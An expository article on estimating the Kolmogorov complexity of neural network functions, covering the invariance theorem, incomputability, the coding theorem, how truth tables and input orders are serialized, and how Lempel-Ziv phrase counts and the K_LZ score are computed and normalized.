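# Estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of neural network outputs with Lempel-Ziv parsing and compression

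## Kolmogorov complexity and why network studies must estimate it

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string. A run of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because very few such records can be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and it became central to algorithmic information theory, which studies the information content of individual objects. Neural network researchers use Kolmogorov complexity to define "simple" precisely.

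Network studies need to estimate Kolmogorov complexity because of a puzzle about learning. A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that they can match almost any set of examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the training images of a standard data set random labels, and the networks still learned those labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also classified new images well. Classical learning theory bounds the error on new data only when the set of functions a learner can reach is small, and here it plainly was not.

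In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on Boolean functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, hence 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. If a learner is given the right answers for 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions still fit. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

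The proposed explanation is that networks fit data with simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, attributed this preference to the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function it computes. They argued that randomly drawn weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, before any training. If real-world data also come from simple functions, this preference helps networks generalize.

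The claim that neural networks tend to produce simple outputs needs a measure of simplicity defined independently of networks. If "simple" meant "of the kind that networks tend to produce", the claim would be true by definition. Weight size is also a property of the network, so treating small weights as a sign of simplicity requires connecting them to an independent measure. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attempts this connection, arguing that the usual practice of keeping weights small already strongly favours algorithmically simple functions. Kolmogorov complexity can serve as the independent measure because its definition refers only to a string and a general-purpose computer.

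### The definition and its constant

Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. Give it a binary string p as its program, and it either halts with some output or runs for ever. The complexity of a string x is then

K(x) = the smallest length |p| among all programs p with U(p) = x.

Shen (2015) emphasises in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that this definition concerns only decompression. The short program must reproduce x, but nobody has to know how to find it, and it may take any amount of time to run.

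The conditional complexity K(x|y) has the same definition, except that the computer receives a second string, y, along with the program. Shen gives the example of sending a text to a friend who already owns a similar one. The more she has, the less one needs to send. K(x|y) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, since a program can ignore y. In network studies, y is typically the network's architecture and the number of inputs. When both have short descriptions, K(x|y) and K(x) are close.

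The definition depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem, the theory's founding result, limits the effect of this choice. A program v for U can interpret programs written for another computer V. Putting v in front of any program for V gives a program that runs on U and produces the same output. Hence K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v| for every string x. If V is universal in the same sense, the argument also works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

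The choice of computer matters little for long strings. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's remark that for "reasonable" computers the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique. The novel has millions of characters, so an interpreter of a few thousand bits adds relatively little to its complexity.

A Boolean function of seven inputs, however, makes a string of 128 bits, the size of sixteen characters of text, which is far shorter than an interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another. The choice of computer can also change which strings are simpler than others. For any 128-bit string w, no matter how irregular, we can build a computer that outputs w when its program is the single bit 0, and that otherwise drops a leading 1 and passes the rest to U. On this computer w has complexity 1, while the complexity of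 every other string rises by at most one bit. The new computer still satisfies the invariance theorem, even though it can make one of the most complex strings one of the simplest. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) states that if the two computers are chosen after the string is given, the gap between the string's complexities on them "can be literally anything".

Sterkenburg thinks this dependence on the choice of computer is a serious problem. He grants that a network's bias may resemble that of a popular compression algorithm, and that this could matter, but he doubts that it is useful or even meaningful to treat such a bias as a stand-in for a universal one. However, a computer contrived to give chosen strings very short programs can do so for only a few strings, because there are only a few very short programs. The choice of computer can therefore change a conclusion about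 a single 128-bit function much more easily than a conclusion about most of them.

### Why most strings are complex

The limit comes from counting. There is one string of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than n − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) < 2^(n−c).

Each program outputs at most one string, so a fraction smaller than 2^−c of the 2^n strings of length n can have a program more than c bits shorter than the string. For n = 128, fewer than one string in a thousand has complexity below 118, and fewer than one in 268 million has complexity below 100. The argument does not depend on the computer, so it holds for every U and for every file compressor.

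A seven-input Boolean function chosen uniformly at random almost never has a short description. If networks with random weights often produce functions with short descriptions, some mechanism must account for the difference.

### Upper bounds without lower bounds

No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. The proof is a version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve words. If a program could compute K, a second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above m. The second program would consist of a fixed part, say 1,000 bits, and the number m, which takes about log2(m) bits to write. For m = 2,000, it would be about 1,011 bits long but would print a string that has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction.

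Shen uses the same argument to prove a stronger result. If a computable procedure never outputs a value greater than K(x), then its outputs never exceed some fixed constant, however complex the strings are. No such procedure can therefore give useful lower bounds for strings whose complexity is far above its constant.

Formal proof does not get around this problem. Chaitin showed that for any formal theory that proves only truths, such as standard set theory if it is sound, there is a number c such that the theory never proves "K(x) > n" for any string x and any n ≥ c. Shen puts c at no more than roughly 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and computer. A string recording a million coin tosses therefore has complexity above 100,000 with overwhelming probability, but set theory cannot prove this for that particular string.

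For 128-bit strings the obstacle is slightly different. Complexity values near 100 may lie below Chaitin's limit, so it might be possible to prove, for a particular computer, that a particular string is that complex. But the proof would have to rule out every program of 100 bits or fewer, about 2^101 of them, and some of these may run forever without anyone being able to prove that they do. Researchers who run experiments on networks don't have such proofs.

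K(x) can, however, be approximated from above. One can run every program of length up to |x| plus a constant for t steps and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, the recorded length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows that no procedure decides whether the current recorded length equals K(x), and that for any fixed running time and any margin, the recorded length is too high by at least that margin for infinitely many strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that exhibiting a program that prints x establishes an upper bound on K(x), but that in general nothing certifies that the program is the shortest.

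A file compressor gives an upper bound of this kind, provided that someone can recover the original from its output. The compressed file together with the decompression software is a program for x, so

K(x) ≤ length of the compressed file + length of the decoder + a small constant.

Some compressors give a much looser bound than others. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the leading entry in a public benchmark, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97. Both figures include the size of the software. Nobody could have told from the gzip file alone that it could be shrunk by more than two thirds, and nobody knows how far the 97 megabytes could still be reduced.

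For a 128-bit string, the decoder alone is longer than the string, so a bound that includes it is worse than the trivial bound from a program that quotes the string in full. Researchers who work with such strings therefore leave the decoder out. This omission alone does little harm to comparisons, because the same constant is missing from every score. The gap between the bound and the true complexity is a more serious problem because it varies from string to string. If one function scores near its true complexity and another scores far above it, the two can be ranked in the wrong order.

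Compressors overestimate complexity most for strings whose regularity they cannot detect. The digits of π are one example, and the output of a pseudorandom number generator is another. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) point out in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* that such output must have low complexity because a short algorithm produces it, even though ordinary compressors give it a high complexity estimate. Vitányi defends the use of compressors by explicitly assuming that natural data contain few hidden constructions of this sort. Valle Pérez and colleagues make a similar assumption about the functions that networks compute, and call the question of when it holds "a deep problem".

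A low score is therefore more trustworthy than a high one. When a decodable compressor gives a low score, the short file it produces shows that the string has a short description. A high score may mean that the string is complex, or only that the compressor missed a pattern. A missed pattern is unlikely for strings drawn uniformly at random, because few strings have short descriptions, but network outputs are not drawn that way.

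### Algorithmic probability and the coding theorem

The idea that a network should favour simple functions comes from considering what a universal computer does with a random program. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular program p comes up with probability 2^−|p|. The algorithmic probability P(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that output x. To keep the sum of P(x) over all strings at or below 1, the computer must recognise the end of a program unaided, so no program can be the beginning of another. This restriction raises the complexity of an n-bit string by at most an amount of order log n.

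Levin's coding theorem, from the early 1970s, relates the two quantities by P(x) ≈ 2^−K(x). A string with a short program is therefore a likely output of a random program, and each extra bit of complexity about halves the probability. The lower bound follows immediately, since the shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to P(x) on its own.

The other half of the theorem shows that a string cannot be probable only because many long programs produce it; it must also have a short program. Shen's proof uses a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and tracks the total probability found so far for each string. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of one half, the procedure reserves a code word for x about two bits longer than that probability requires. Because the probabilities sum to at most 1, the code words do not run out. In the end, x has a code word of about −log2 P(x) +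 2 bits, and a decoder can recover x from it by repeating the procedure. The decoder has a fixed length, which becomes the constant in the theorem, K(x) = −log2 P(x) + O(1).

The constant in this theorem is also a problem. Vitányi judges it to be much larger than 100 bits, because the decoder is itself a complicated program. An uncertainty of 100 bits in K corresponds to a factor of about 10^30 in probability, which is most of the range available to 128-bit strings, so the theorem, taken literally, barely constrains their probabilities.

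A network is also far more limited than a universal computer. Its weights correspond to the random program and its function to the output, but computing the function from the weights always finishes. A related upper bound on probability applies to simple computable maps of this type. It uses a computable estimate in place of K and has two constants that depend on the map. There is no matching lower bound, so a simple function may still be rare if the network is bad at producing it. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the bound works in practice well outside the conditions under which it has been proved, and they list the reason as an open question.

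The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the analogy holds, the probability of each string falls as 2^−K, so the two factors cancel, and a network with random weights spreads its probability about evenly over levels of complexity instead of putting nearly all of it on the most complex functions. Mingard and colleagues propose that this cancellation keeps large networks from overfitting.

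### From network to conclusion

To test the proposal in the seven-input case, a researcher draws or trains a set of weights, runs the network on all 128 inputs, and rounds each output to 0 or 1. These outputs define the network's function, and listing them in the numerical order of the inputs gives a 128-bit string. The researcher then estimates the string's complexity, most often by counting the phrases in its Lempel-Ziv parse. After many repetitions, the researcher compares the estimates with how often each function appeared, or with how well the trained networks did on new inputs.

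Estimating K for a network's outputs requires choices that the definition of K does not settle. One is the order of the inputs, which determines the string the estimator receives but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues note, is not a property of the function. Another is the estimator, which determines which regularities lower the estimate. Even if every estimate were exact, inferring good predictions from simplicity would need a separate argument. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the low complexity of an individual function to success on new data without assuming that the data are simple in the same sense.

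## Writing a network's function as a string

To turn a network's function into a string, a researcher has to choose which inputs to run the network on, what order to list them in, and how to write each output as a symbol. These choices make up the serialization of the function.

### Truth tables

When a Boolean function has only a few input variables, a researcher can list every combination of their values. For example, a small network might have two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, which compute intermediate values. The first neuron computes x1 + x2 and the second computes x1 + x2 − 1. Both are ReLU neurons, which replace any negative result with 0. The network's output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, minus 0.5.

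| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Raw output | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Mingard and colleagues list the inputs in ascending binary order, then write 1 for each input if the raw output is above 0 and write 0 otherwise. For this network the result is 0110, the truth-table string of XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

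The string leaves out the inputs because the position of each bit identifies its input. The third bit of a four-bit string, for example, is always the output for 10. Functions of seven inputs correspond one-to-one with 128-bit strings. The length doubles with each additional input, so a function of 20 inputs needs about a million bits and one of 40 needs about a trillion.

Thresholding discards the size of the output. In the example, the final −0.5 could be any number above −1 and at most 0 without changing the string. This helps when researchers count how often random weights produce each function. Two random draws almost never give identical raw outputs, so without the threshold nearly every count would be one.

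### The order of the inputs

Ascending binary order is only a convention. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order may affect a Lempel-Ziv score, but hold that the effect is negligible as long as the order has low complexity. Mingard and colleagues add that a much more complex order would change the scores, and therefore the distribution of complexity over random networks. They argue that such scores would not capture the true complexity, because specifying the order would take extra bits.

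There are 128! ways to order 128 inputs, so an arbitrary order takes log2(128!) ≈ 716 bits to specify, more than five times the length of the output string. Suppose a researcher shuffles the inputs once and then records the outputs of a function that returns the first bit of each input. The string now has 64 zeros and 64 ones in no apparent pattern. About 2^124 strings have equal numbers of zeros and ones, so almost all of them have complexity near 124 bits or higher. The function is still simple, and all the irregularity comes from the shuffle. Someone who had the shuffled list could rebuild the string with a short program, but a Lempel-Ziv parse uses only the string.

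For simple orders, the claim that order has a negligible effect is correct for Kolmogorov complexity itself. If a short program converts one order into another, the two strings differ in complexity by at most roughly the length of that program. Relabelling the inputs, so that the old input 3 becomes input 1 for example, is one such conversion. Seven inputs can be labelled in 7! = 5,040 ways, and log2(5,040) is about 12.3, so specifying a relabelling takes under 13 bits, plus a fixed program that applies it.

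The estimates used in practice are less stable. The usual estimator, K_LZ, cuts the string into phrases, each of which copies earlier text for as long as possible and then adds one symbol. A copy may overlap the text it is producing, and the last phrase may end without an added symbol if it reaches the end of the string. K_LZ is the average number of phrases from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log2 of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 bits.

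Seven functions each copy one input and ignore the other six. The function that copies the first input outputs 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Its first phrase is a single 0, its second copies 63 zeros and adds a 1, and its third copies ones to the end. These three phrases give K_LZ = 21. Copying the last input gives 0101…, which also has three phrases: 0, then 1, then a copy that runs to the end. Copying the sixth input gives 0011 repeated, which splits into 0, 01, 10 and a final copy. The fourth phrase raises the score to 28. The second through fifth inputs also give 28, because their strings differ from this one only in the length of the runs.

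| Function | String in ascending binary order | Phrases | K_LZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy input 1 | 64 zeros, then 64 ones | 3 | 21 |
| Copy input 2 | 32 zeros, then 32 ones, twice over | 4 | 28 |
| Copy input 6 | 0011, 32 times | 4 | 28 |
| Copy input 7 | 01, 64 times | 3 | 21 |
| XOR of inputs 6 and 7 | 0110, 32 times | 4 | 28 |
| XOR of inputs 2 and 5 | runs of 4 and 8 | 7 | 49 |
| Majority of all seven inputs | runs of many lengths | 10 | 70 |

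The seven copying functions differ only in which input they copy. A fully connected network whose first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution produces all seven with the same probability, because swapping two inputs is equivalent to swapping two columns of weights, and both arrangements are equally likely. The difference between 21 and 28 is therefore an artefact of how the functions are written as strings.

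The artefact can be larger. XOR of the last two inputs scores 28, but XOR of the second and fifth scores 49. These two functions are equally probable, but if each bit of complexity halved a function's probability, the 21-bit gap would make one about two million times as probable as the other. Such gaps spread equally probable functions horizontally in a plot of probability against K_LZ, which blurs any relation between the two quantities.

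Simple orders that do more than relabel the inputs can change the score even further. The majority function outputs 1 when at least four of its seven inputs are 1, and a single neuron with equal weights can compute it. In ascending binary order, its string has ten phrases whether read forwards or backwards, so K_LZ = 70. If the inputs are instead listed by how many ones they contain, with ties broken by binary value, the 64 inputs with at most three ones come first. The majority function's string is then 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, with a score of 21. Copying the first input produces this same string in the usual order. The new order doesn't lower the copying function's score, because it mixes that function's zeros and ones.

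These functions were picked to expose the problem, so they cannot show how much the order matters for typical network outputs. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared orders directly for networks with two real-valued inputs. They read the outputs on a square grid along snake, zig-zag and spiral paths, and the Lempel-Ziv scores hardly differed. This is reassuring for large grids, but all three paths mostly move between nearby points, so they preserve much of the same local structure. The strings also had thousands of symbols, so a few extra phrases mattered much less than they do in 128 bits.

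### Averaging and minimizing over orders

One remedy is to compute K_LZ for all 5,040 relabellings of the inputs and take the average. Every copying function then scores (2 × 21 + 5 × 28)/7 = 26, and equivalent functions always get the same score. However, a study of a million distinct functions would need about five billion scores instead of a million. Averaging over a random subset of relabellings would take less computation but add some sampling noise. K_LZ already does a little of this averaging, since it averages over reading the string forwards and backwards, and reading it backwards is the same as listing the inputs in descending order.

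Averaging over relabellings leaves the majority function's score at 70. The function treats all input bits alike, so its string is the same under every relabelling. To lower the score, the average would also have to cover orders such as sorting the inputs by their number of ones, and someone would have to choose which orders to include.

Taking the minimum instead of the average seems closer to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, which also takes a minimum, but a description that uses a special order has to include that order. If naming any one of the 5,040 relabellings adds 12.3 bits, a function that copies a middle input would score 21 + 12.3 = 33.3, which is worse than its ordinary score of 28. XOR of the second and fifth inputs would still improve, from 49 to about 40. A code with shorter names for simple relabellings would lower scores further, but choosing the code brings back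 some of the arbitrariness that the minimum was meant to remove.

The minimum score over all orders is useless if we don't count the bits needed to specify the order. For any function with equal numbers of zeros and ones, we can list the inputs with output 0 first and those with output 1 second. The string is then 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and its score is 21, even if the function was chosen by coin tosses. The order now encodes the function, and specifying which 64 inputs come second takes about 124 bits, nearly as many as writing out the function.

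Another option is to measure complexity without a string. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measure the size of a small Boolean expression for each function, and how often the function's output changes when one or two input bits change. Neither measure depends on the input order, but both have weaknesses. For example, parity outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. A one-line program can compute it, but the type of expression they use, an OR of ANDs, needs 64 terms for seven inputs.

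### Real-valued outputs

Many networks output a quantity, such as the brightness of a pixel, and thresholding it at 0 could discard most of what the network computes. Teney and colleagues sampled networks with two inputs between −1 and 1 and one real output. They used 64 values for each input, giving a grid of 4,096 points. The outputs form a picture of the function when displayed as shades of grey.

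Those 4,096 outputs are usually all different, so if each distinct number counted as its own symbol, no symbol would repeat and almost every function would get the same score. *Neural Redshift* therefore splits the range between a network's lowest and highest output into ten evenly spaced levels and replaces each output with its level. It then reads the grid column by column, runs a Lempel-Ziv compressor on the sequence, and uses the size of the compressor's dictionary as the complexity score.

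They describe the choice of ten levels as arbitrary and report that a much finer scale has virtually no effect if the grid is large enough. The grid must be large enough because, on a fixed grid, making the levels ever finer eventually makes every output unique again.

Because each network's own range sets the levels, multiplying all of its outputs by a thousand leaves the string unchanged, which makes sense if only the shape of the function matters. But a network whose output ripples between 0.500 and 0.501 also gets the same string as one with the same ripples between 0 and 1, even though the first network's output is constant for many purposes. A single extreme output can stretch the range so far that most other outputs fall into one or two levels, which lowers the score.

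A fixed scale avoids these effects but makes the result depend on where the scale lies. The simplest fixed scale is a threshold at 0. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2026) mentions thresholding at the mean as another way to get a binary string. If all outputs lie between 1 and 2, a threshold at 0 produces a constant string, while a threshold at the mean produces both symbols unless the outputs are all equal. Thresholding at 0 shows whether the network's decision ever changes, and thresholding at the mean shows how its output varies.

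### Several classes and other kinds of output

For a network that sorts inputs into ten classes, the string can use an alphabet of ten symbols, with one symbol in the string for each input. The number of phrases does not depend on which symbol stands for which class, because the parse depends only on which symbols match. This no longer holds if each class is written as a four-bit number, because phrases can then start in the middle of a number, and classes whose numbers share bits look more alike than other classes. Scores for two classes and for ten also need different scales, since a random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for two classes.

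Wadhwa and colleagues change the network instead. They compare versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that run partly on simulated quantum circuits. Their models classify images into ten classes or generate molecules, so none has a single binary output. For the complexity test, they replace the final layer with a small one that gives a binary output and remove components such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then set the weights at random, feed in all 32 five-bit inputs in ascending order, and compute K_LZ for the resulting 32-bit string. They repeat this 100,000 times for each model.

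The string describes the altered network on five-bit inputs, not how the original network classifies images, but it may still reveal something about the architecture. Across variants of the image classifier, a summary of the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with accuracy on test images after training, so variants with a stronger bias towards simple strings tended to do better. The ten variants with the strongest bias reached about 47 per cent accuracy, only slightly above the roughly 45 per cent reached by the ten with the weakest. This supports using the test to choose among related designs, but it does not estimate the complexity of any trained image classifier.

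Language models allow a more direct approach because their outputs are already sequences. *Neural Redshift* applies the Lempel-Ziv algorithm to the output of an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model starts from one random token, which is a word or piece of a word, and repeatedly adds the most probable next token until it has produced 100. The algorithm then runs on the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary. The function of such a model maps the preceding text to the next token, so the string samples that function at 100 inputs, most of which the model itself has written. Two models can therefore receive quite different inputs in this test, whereas truth-table strings always compare functions on the same inputs.

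### Labels on a sample of images

A full truth table for an image classifier is too large to write out. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 data set, takes 24,576 bits, so there are 2^24,576 possible inputs. Researchers so restrict the function to a sample of images. Mingard and colleagues define a network's function by its labels on the training and test images, so two networks that give the same labels to all of those images count as the same function, even if they label other images differently. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one experiment.

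The Kolmogorov complexity of the string of labels a network outputs is the wrong measure of how simple its function is. Suppose we label 1,000 photographs, giving a 1 to the brighter half and a 0 to the rest. This rule is very simple, but if the photographs are in arbitrary order, the labels form an arbitrary sequence of 500 zeros and 500 ones. There are about 2^995 such sequences, and almost all of them have a complexity close to 995 bits or higher. Labels chosen by coin tosses would have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the complexity of the label string alone hardly distinguishes this simple rule from random labelling.

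The relevant quantity is the conditional complexity K(labels | images). For the brightness rule this is small, since a short program can measure the brightness of each photograph and compare it with the others. For coin tosses it stays near 1,000 bits. More generally, if a function f produced the labels, then

K(labels | images) ≤ K(f) + a constant.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives a general definition of mutual algorithmic information, which measures what two objects share. Up to a small logarithmic term, it equals K(x) − K(x|y), the number of bits that knowing y saves in describing x. Knowing the images saves nearly all of the 995 bits under the brightness rule and almost none under coin tosses.

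Conditioning also resolves the problem of order. Sorting the photographs by brightness would turn the labels into 500 zeros followed by 500 ones. Someone without the photographs would need about 995 bits to specify which ones belong in the second half, but someone who has them can sort them with a short program. In the Boolean case, the complete list of 128 inputs in ascending order has a short description, so being given the list saves almost no bits. The complexity of a truth-table string can therefore stand for the complexity of the function, unlike the complexity of a string of image labels.

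K(labels | images) is difficult to estimate. Compressing the images with and without the labels and subtracting the two sizes works poorly, because a general file compressor can't detect that a label depends on the average of thousands of pixel values. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which take up about 24.6 million bits, the compressor would use nearly the full 1,000 bits for the labels even if they followed such a rule. A better estimate requires a method that can learn the rule connecting images to labels, such as a code built on a model that predicts each label from its image. For their image experiments, Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which doesn't require a string. It is the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input the network labels differently.

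One can also choose inputs that have a natural order. For networks that take images, Teney and colleagues pick random corners of the space of possible inputs, where every input value is at its minimum or maximum, and evaluate the network at regular steps along straight lines from one corner to the next. Neighbouring symbols in the string then come from neighbouring inputs, so a smoothly varying function gives a regular string. They apply the Lempel-Ziv algorithm to the differences between successive values, so that 10, 12, 15, 18 becomes 2, 3, 3, because they found this more stable. However, the points on these lines look nothing like photographs, so the score may reflect how the network behaves on inputs that never occur in real data.

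### Strings of outputs and strings of weights

A network's weights can also be written as a string, as they are in a computer's memory, but that string's complexity can be very different from the function's. The XOR network above has nine weights and biases. Swapping its two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function, and so does doubling one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight.

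These redundancies are much greater in a larger network. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which has 2,001 weights and biases. At 32 bits each, these parameters take up about 64,000 bits, while the function needs at most 128. The neurons in the two hidden layers can be arranged in (40!)^2 ways without changing the function. Specifying one arrangement takes about 318 bits, more than twice the length of the whole truth table.

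Simplicity bias depends on this difference between weights and functions. A list of random weights almost certainly has no short description, but a network with those weights may still compute a constant function. If researchers measured complexity from the weights, nearly all random networks would look about equally complex, so they would find no simplicity bias.

The two complexities are related in only one direction. A short program can read the weights, place them in the architecture and run the network on every input, so

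K(function) ≤ K(weights) + K(architecture) + a constant.

A network whose weights have a short description therefore computes a simple function, though weights with no short description can also compute a simple function. This inequality is useful for networks that take images, whose truth tables are too large to write out. A compressed file of the weights still gives an upper bound on the complexity of the whole function, including its behaviour on inputs outside any sample. The bound is loose because the file also records details that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons.

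Statistics of the weights are not a safe substitute for the outputs either. *Neural Redshift* reports that shuffling the weights within each layer of trained ReLU networks returned the functions to low complexity, although each layer still contained the same numbers.

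## Lempel-Ziv complexity: the parse, its normalized forms and its guarantees

The phrase counts in the previous section come from a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. They measured a string's complexity by the number of steps needed to build it from left to right, where each step copies a stretch of earlier text and adds one new symbol. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this number is easy to compute.

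### The 1976 parse

Each LZ76 phrase is one such step, using the longest copy available. The truth-table string for the parity of three inputs, 01101001, splits into five phrases, 0|1|10|100|1.

| Phrase | Copied part | Added symbol | Why the copy stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | There is no earlier text |
| 1 | none | 1 | This is the first 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 has not appeared before |
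| 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 has not appeared before |
| 1 | 1 | none | The string ends |

The reversed string, 10010110, also splits into five phrases: 1|0|01|011|0. Since log2 8 = 3, K_LZ is 3 × 5 = 15.

No 8-bit string scores higher than parity, even though parity has a short program. A phrase can be one symbol long only if it introduces a new symbol or ends the string, so six phrases would need at least 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 symbols.

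In a longer string, the parse has more earlier text to copy from. The parity function of seven inputs has 13 phrases in each direction, the longest of them 28 symbols, so its K_LZ is 7 × 13 = 91. From three inputs to seven, each extra input doubles the string's length but adds only two phrases.

Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* that always taking the longest available copy builds the string in as few phrases as any series of copy-and-add steps can. The phrase count is therefore an exact minimum, like Kolmogorov complexity, but over a very small set of programs, which *On the analysis of signals in a permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity* (2017) describes as made of repeated copy-and-paste operations.

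### The 1978 parse

In 1978, Ziv and Lempel published another parse, LZ78, which is easier to turn into a compressor. Each phrase is the shortest stretch that differs from every earlier phrase, so it consists of one whole earlier phrase plus one symbol. As *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* explains, the encoder records which earlier phrase to use and which symbol to add. The decoder can look up the earlier phrase because it builds the same list as it goes. If there are m phrases, identifying one takes about log2 m bits, so the usual figure for the LZ78 code length is m log2 m bits.

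For 01101001, both parses give the same five phrases, and the LZ78 cost is 5 × log2 5 ≈ 11.6. The parses differ on strings with long repetitions, because LZ76 can copy any earlier stretch while LZ78 can extend an earlier phrase by only one symbol. LZ76 splits 128 zeros into two phrases, a single 0 and a copy that fills in the other 127. LZ78 splits them into 16 phrases, which are runs of one to fifteen zeros and a final run of eight, at a cost of 64. The 128-symbol string 0101… has three LZ76 phrases but 22 LZ78 phrases, which cost about 98.

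The maximum LZ78 complexity of a 128-bit string is about 186, reached when its phrases are all 30 strings of one to four bits, followed by six five-bit strings. A constant function has about a third of this complexity, and 0101… has more than half. This leaves only a narrow range of values for distinguishing simple functions, which studies of simplicity bias depend on.

Studies use the name "Lempel-Ziv complexity" for measures based on different parses. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* mentions two studies of brain recordings that both report it, one using LZ76 and the other the compressor in the 7-Zip program. Gzip builds on another scheme, from 1977. In *Properties of maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity strings*, Nunes, Estevez-Rams and colleagues (2013) warn readers to check which scheme the name refers to in a given paper.

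### From a phrase count to a score

The raw LZ76 phrase count m is enough to compare strings only if they have the same length, because longer strings generally have more phrases. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* gives this as its reason for using a normalized score.

The usual normalization divides the number of phrases, m, by n/log2 n, where n is the length of the string. A very long sequence of coin tosses has about n/log2 n phrases, so it scores near 1, while a very repetitive string scores near 0. *Hyperpolarization-Activated Current Induces Period-Doubling Cascades and Chaos in a Cold Thermoreceptor Model* applies this normalization to nerve impulses, using Kaspar and Schuster's counting procedure.

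Multiplying the normalized score by n gives m log2 n, which is roughly on the scale of a description length. Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) use this one-way score in *Beyond Typical Strings*.

K_LZ includes two further changes, both of which Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. One is to average the phrase counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, which allows more distinct values. For example, a string of 127 zeros followed by a 1 has two phrases when read forwards, the same number as 128 zeros. It has three when read backwards, so K_LZ is 2.5 × 7 = 17.5.

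K_LZ also assigns constant strings the value log2 n. The parse produces one phrase for a single 0 but two for any longer run of zeros, which Dingle and colleagues regard as an artefact. They use log2 n instead because a program that prints n zeros needs little more than the number n, which takes about log2 n bits to write.

| Score | Parity of 3 inputs | Parity of 7 inputs | 128 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
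| Phrase count, m | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| m ÷ (n/log2 n) | 1.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| m log2 n | 15 | 91 | 14 |
| K_LZ | 15 | 91 | 7 |

For strings of one length, the first three scores always give the same ranking. K_LZ can rank them differently because it uses both directions.

### What the numbers mean at 128 bits

For a 128-bit string, K_LZ is 3.5 times the total number of phrases in the two directions, so its values are multiples of 3.5. Constant strings score 7. Only four strings have the next value, 17.5, and in each of them the first or last symbol differs from all the others. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million strings uniformly at random, and the highest score they observed was about 179, or 51 phrases over the two directions. Nearly all of the 2^128 functions therefore share at most 48 possible values, from 7 to 179.

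A sensible code for a 128-bit string needs at most 129 bits, because it can write the string out in full and add one bit to signal that it has done so. K_LZ reaches 179 because it counts log2 n = 7 bits for each phrase, while the phrases in the highest-scoring string average only about 5 symbols. If it counted log2 m bits per phrase, as the LZ78 formula does, the same string would score about 119. The choice hardly matters for very long strings, where the ratio of log2 m to log2 n approaches 1, but at 128 bits it changes the score by a third.

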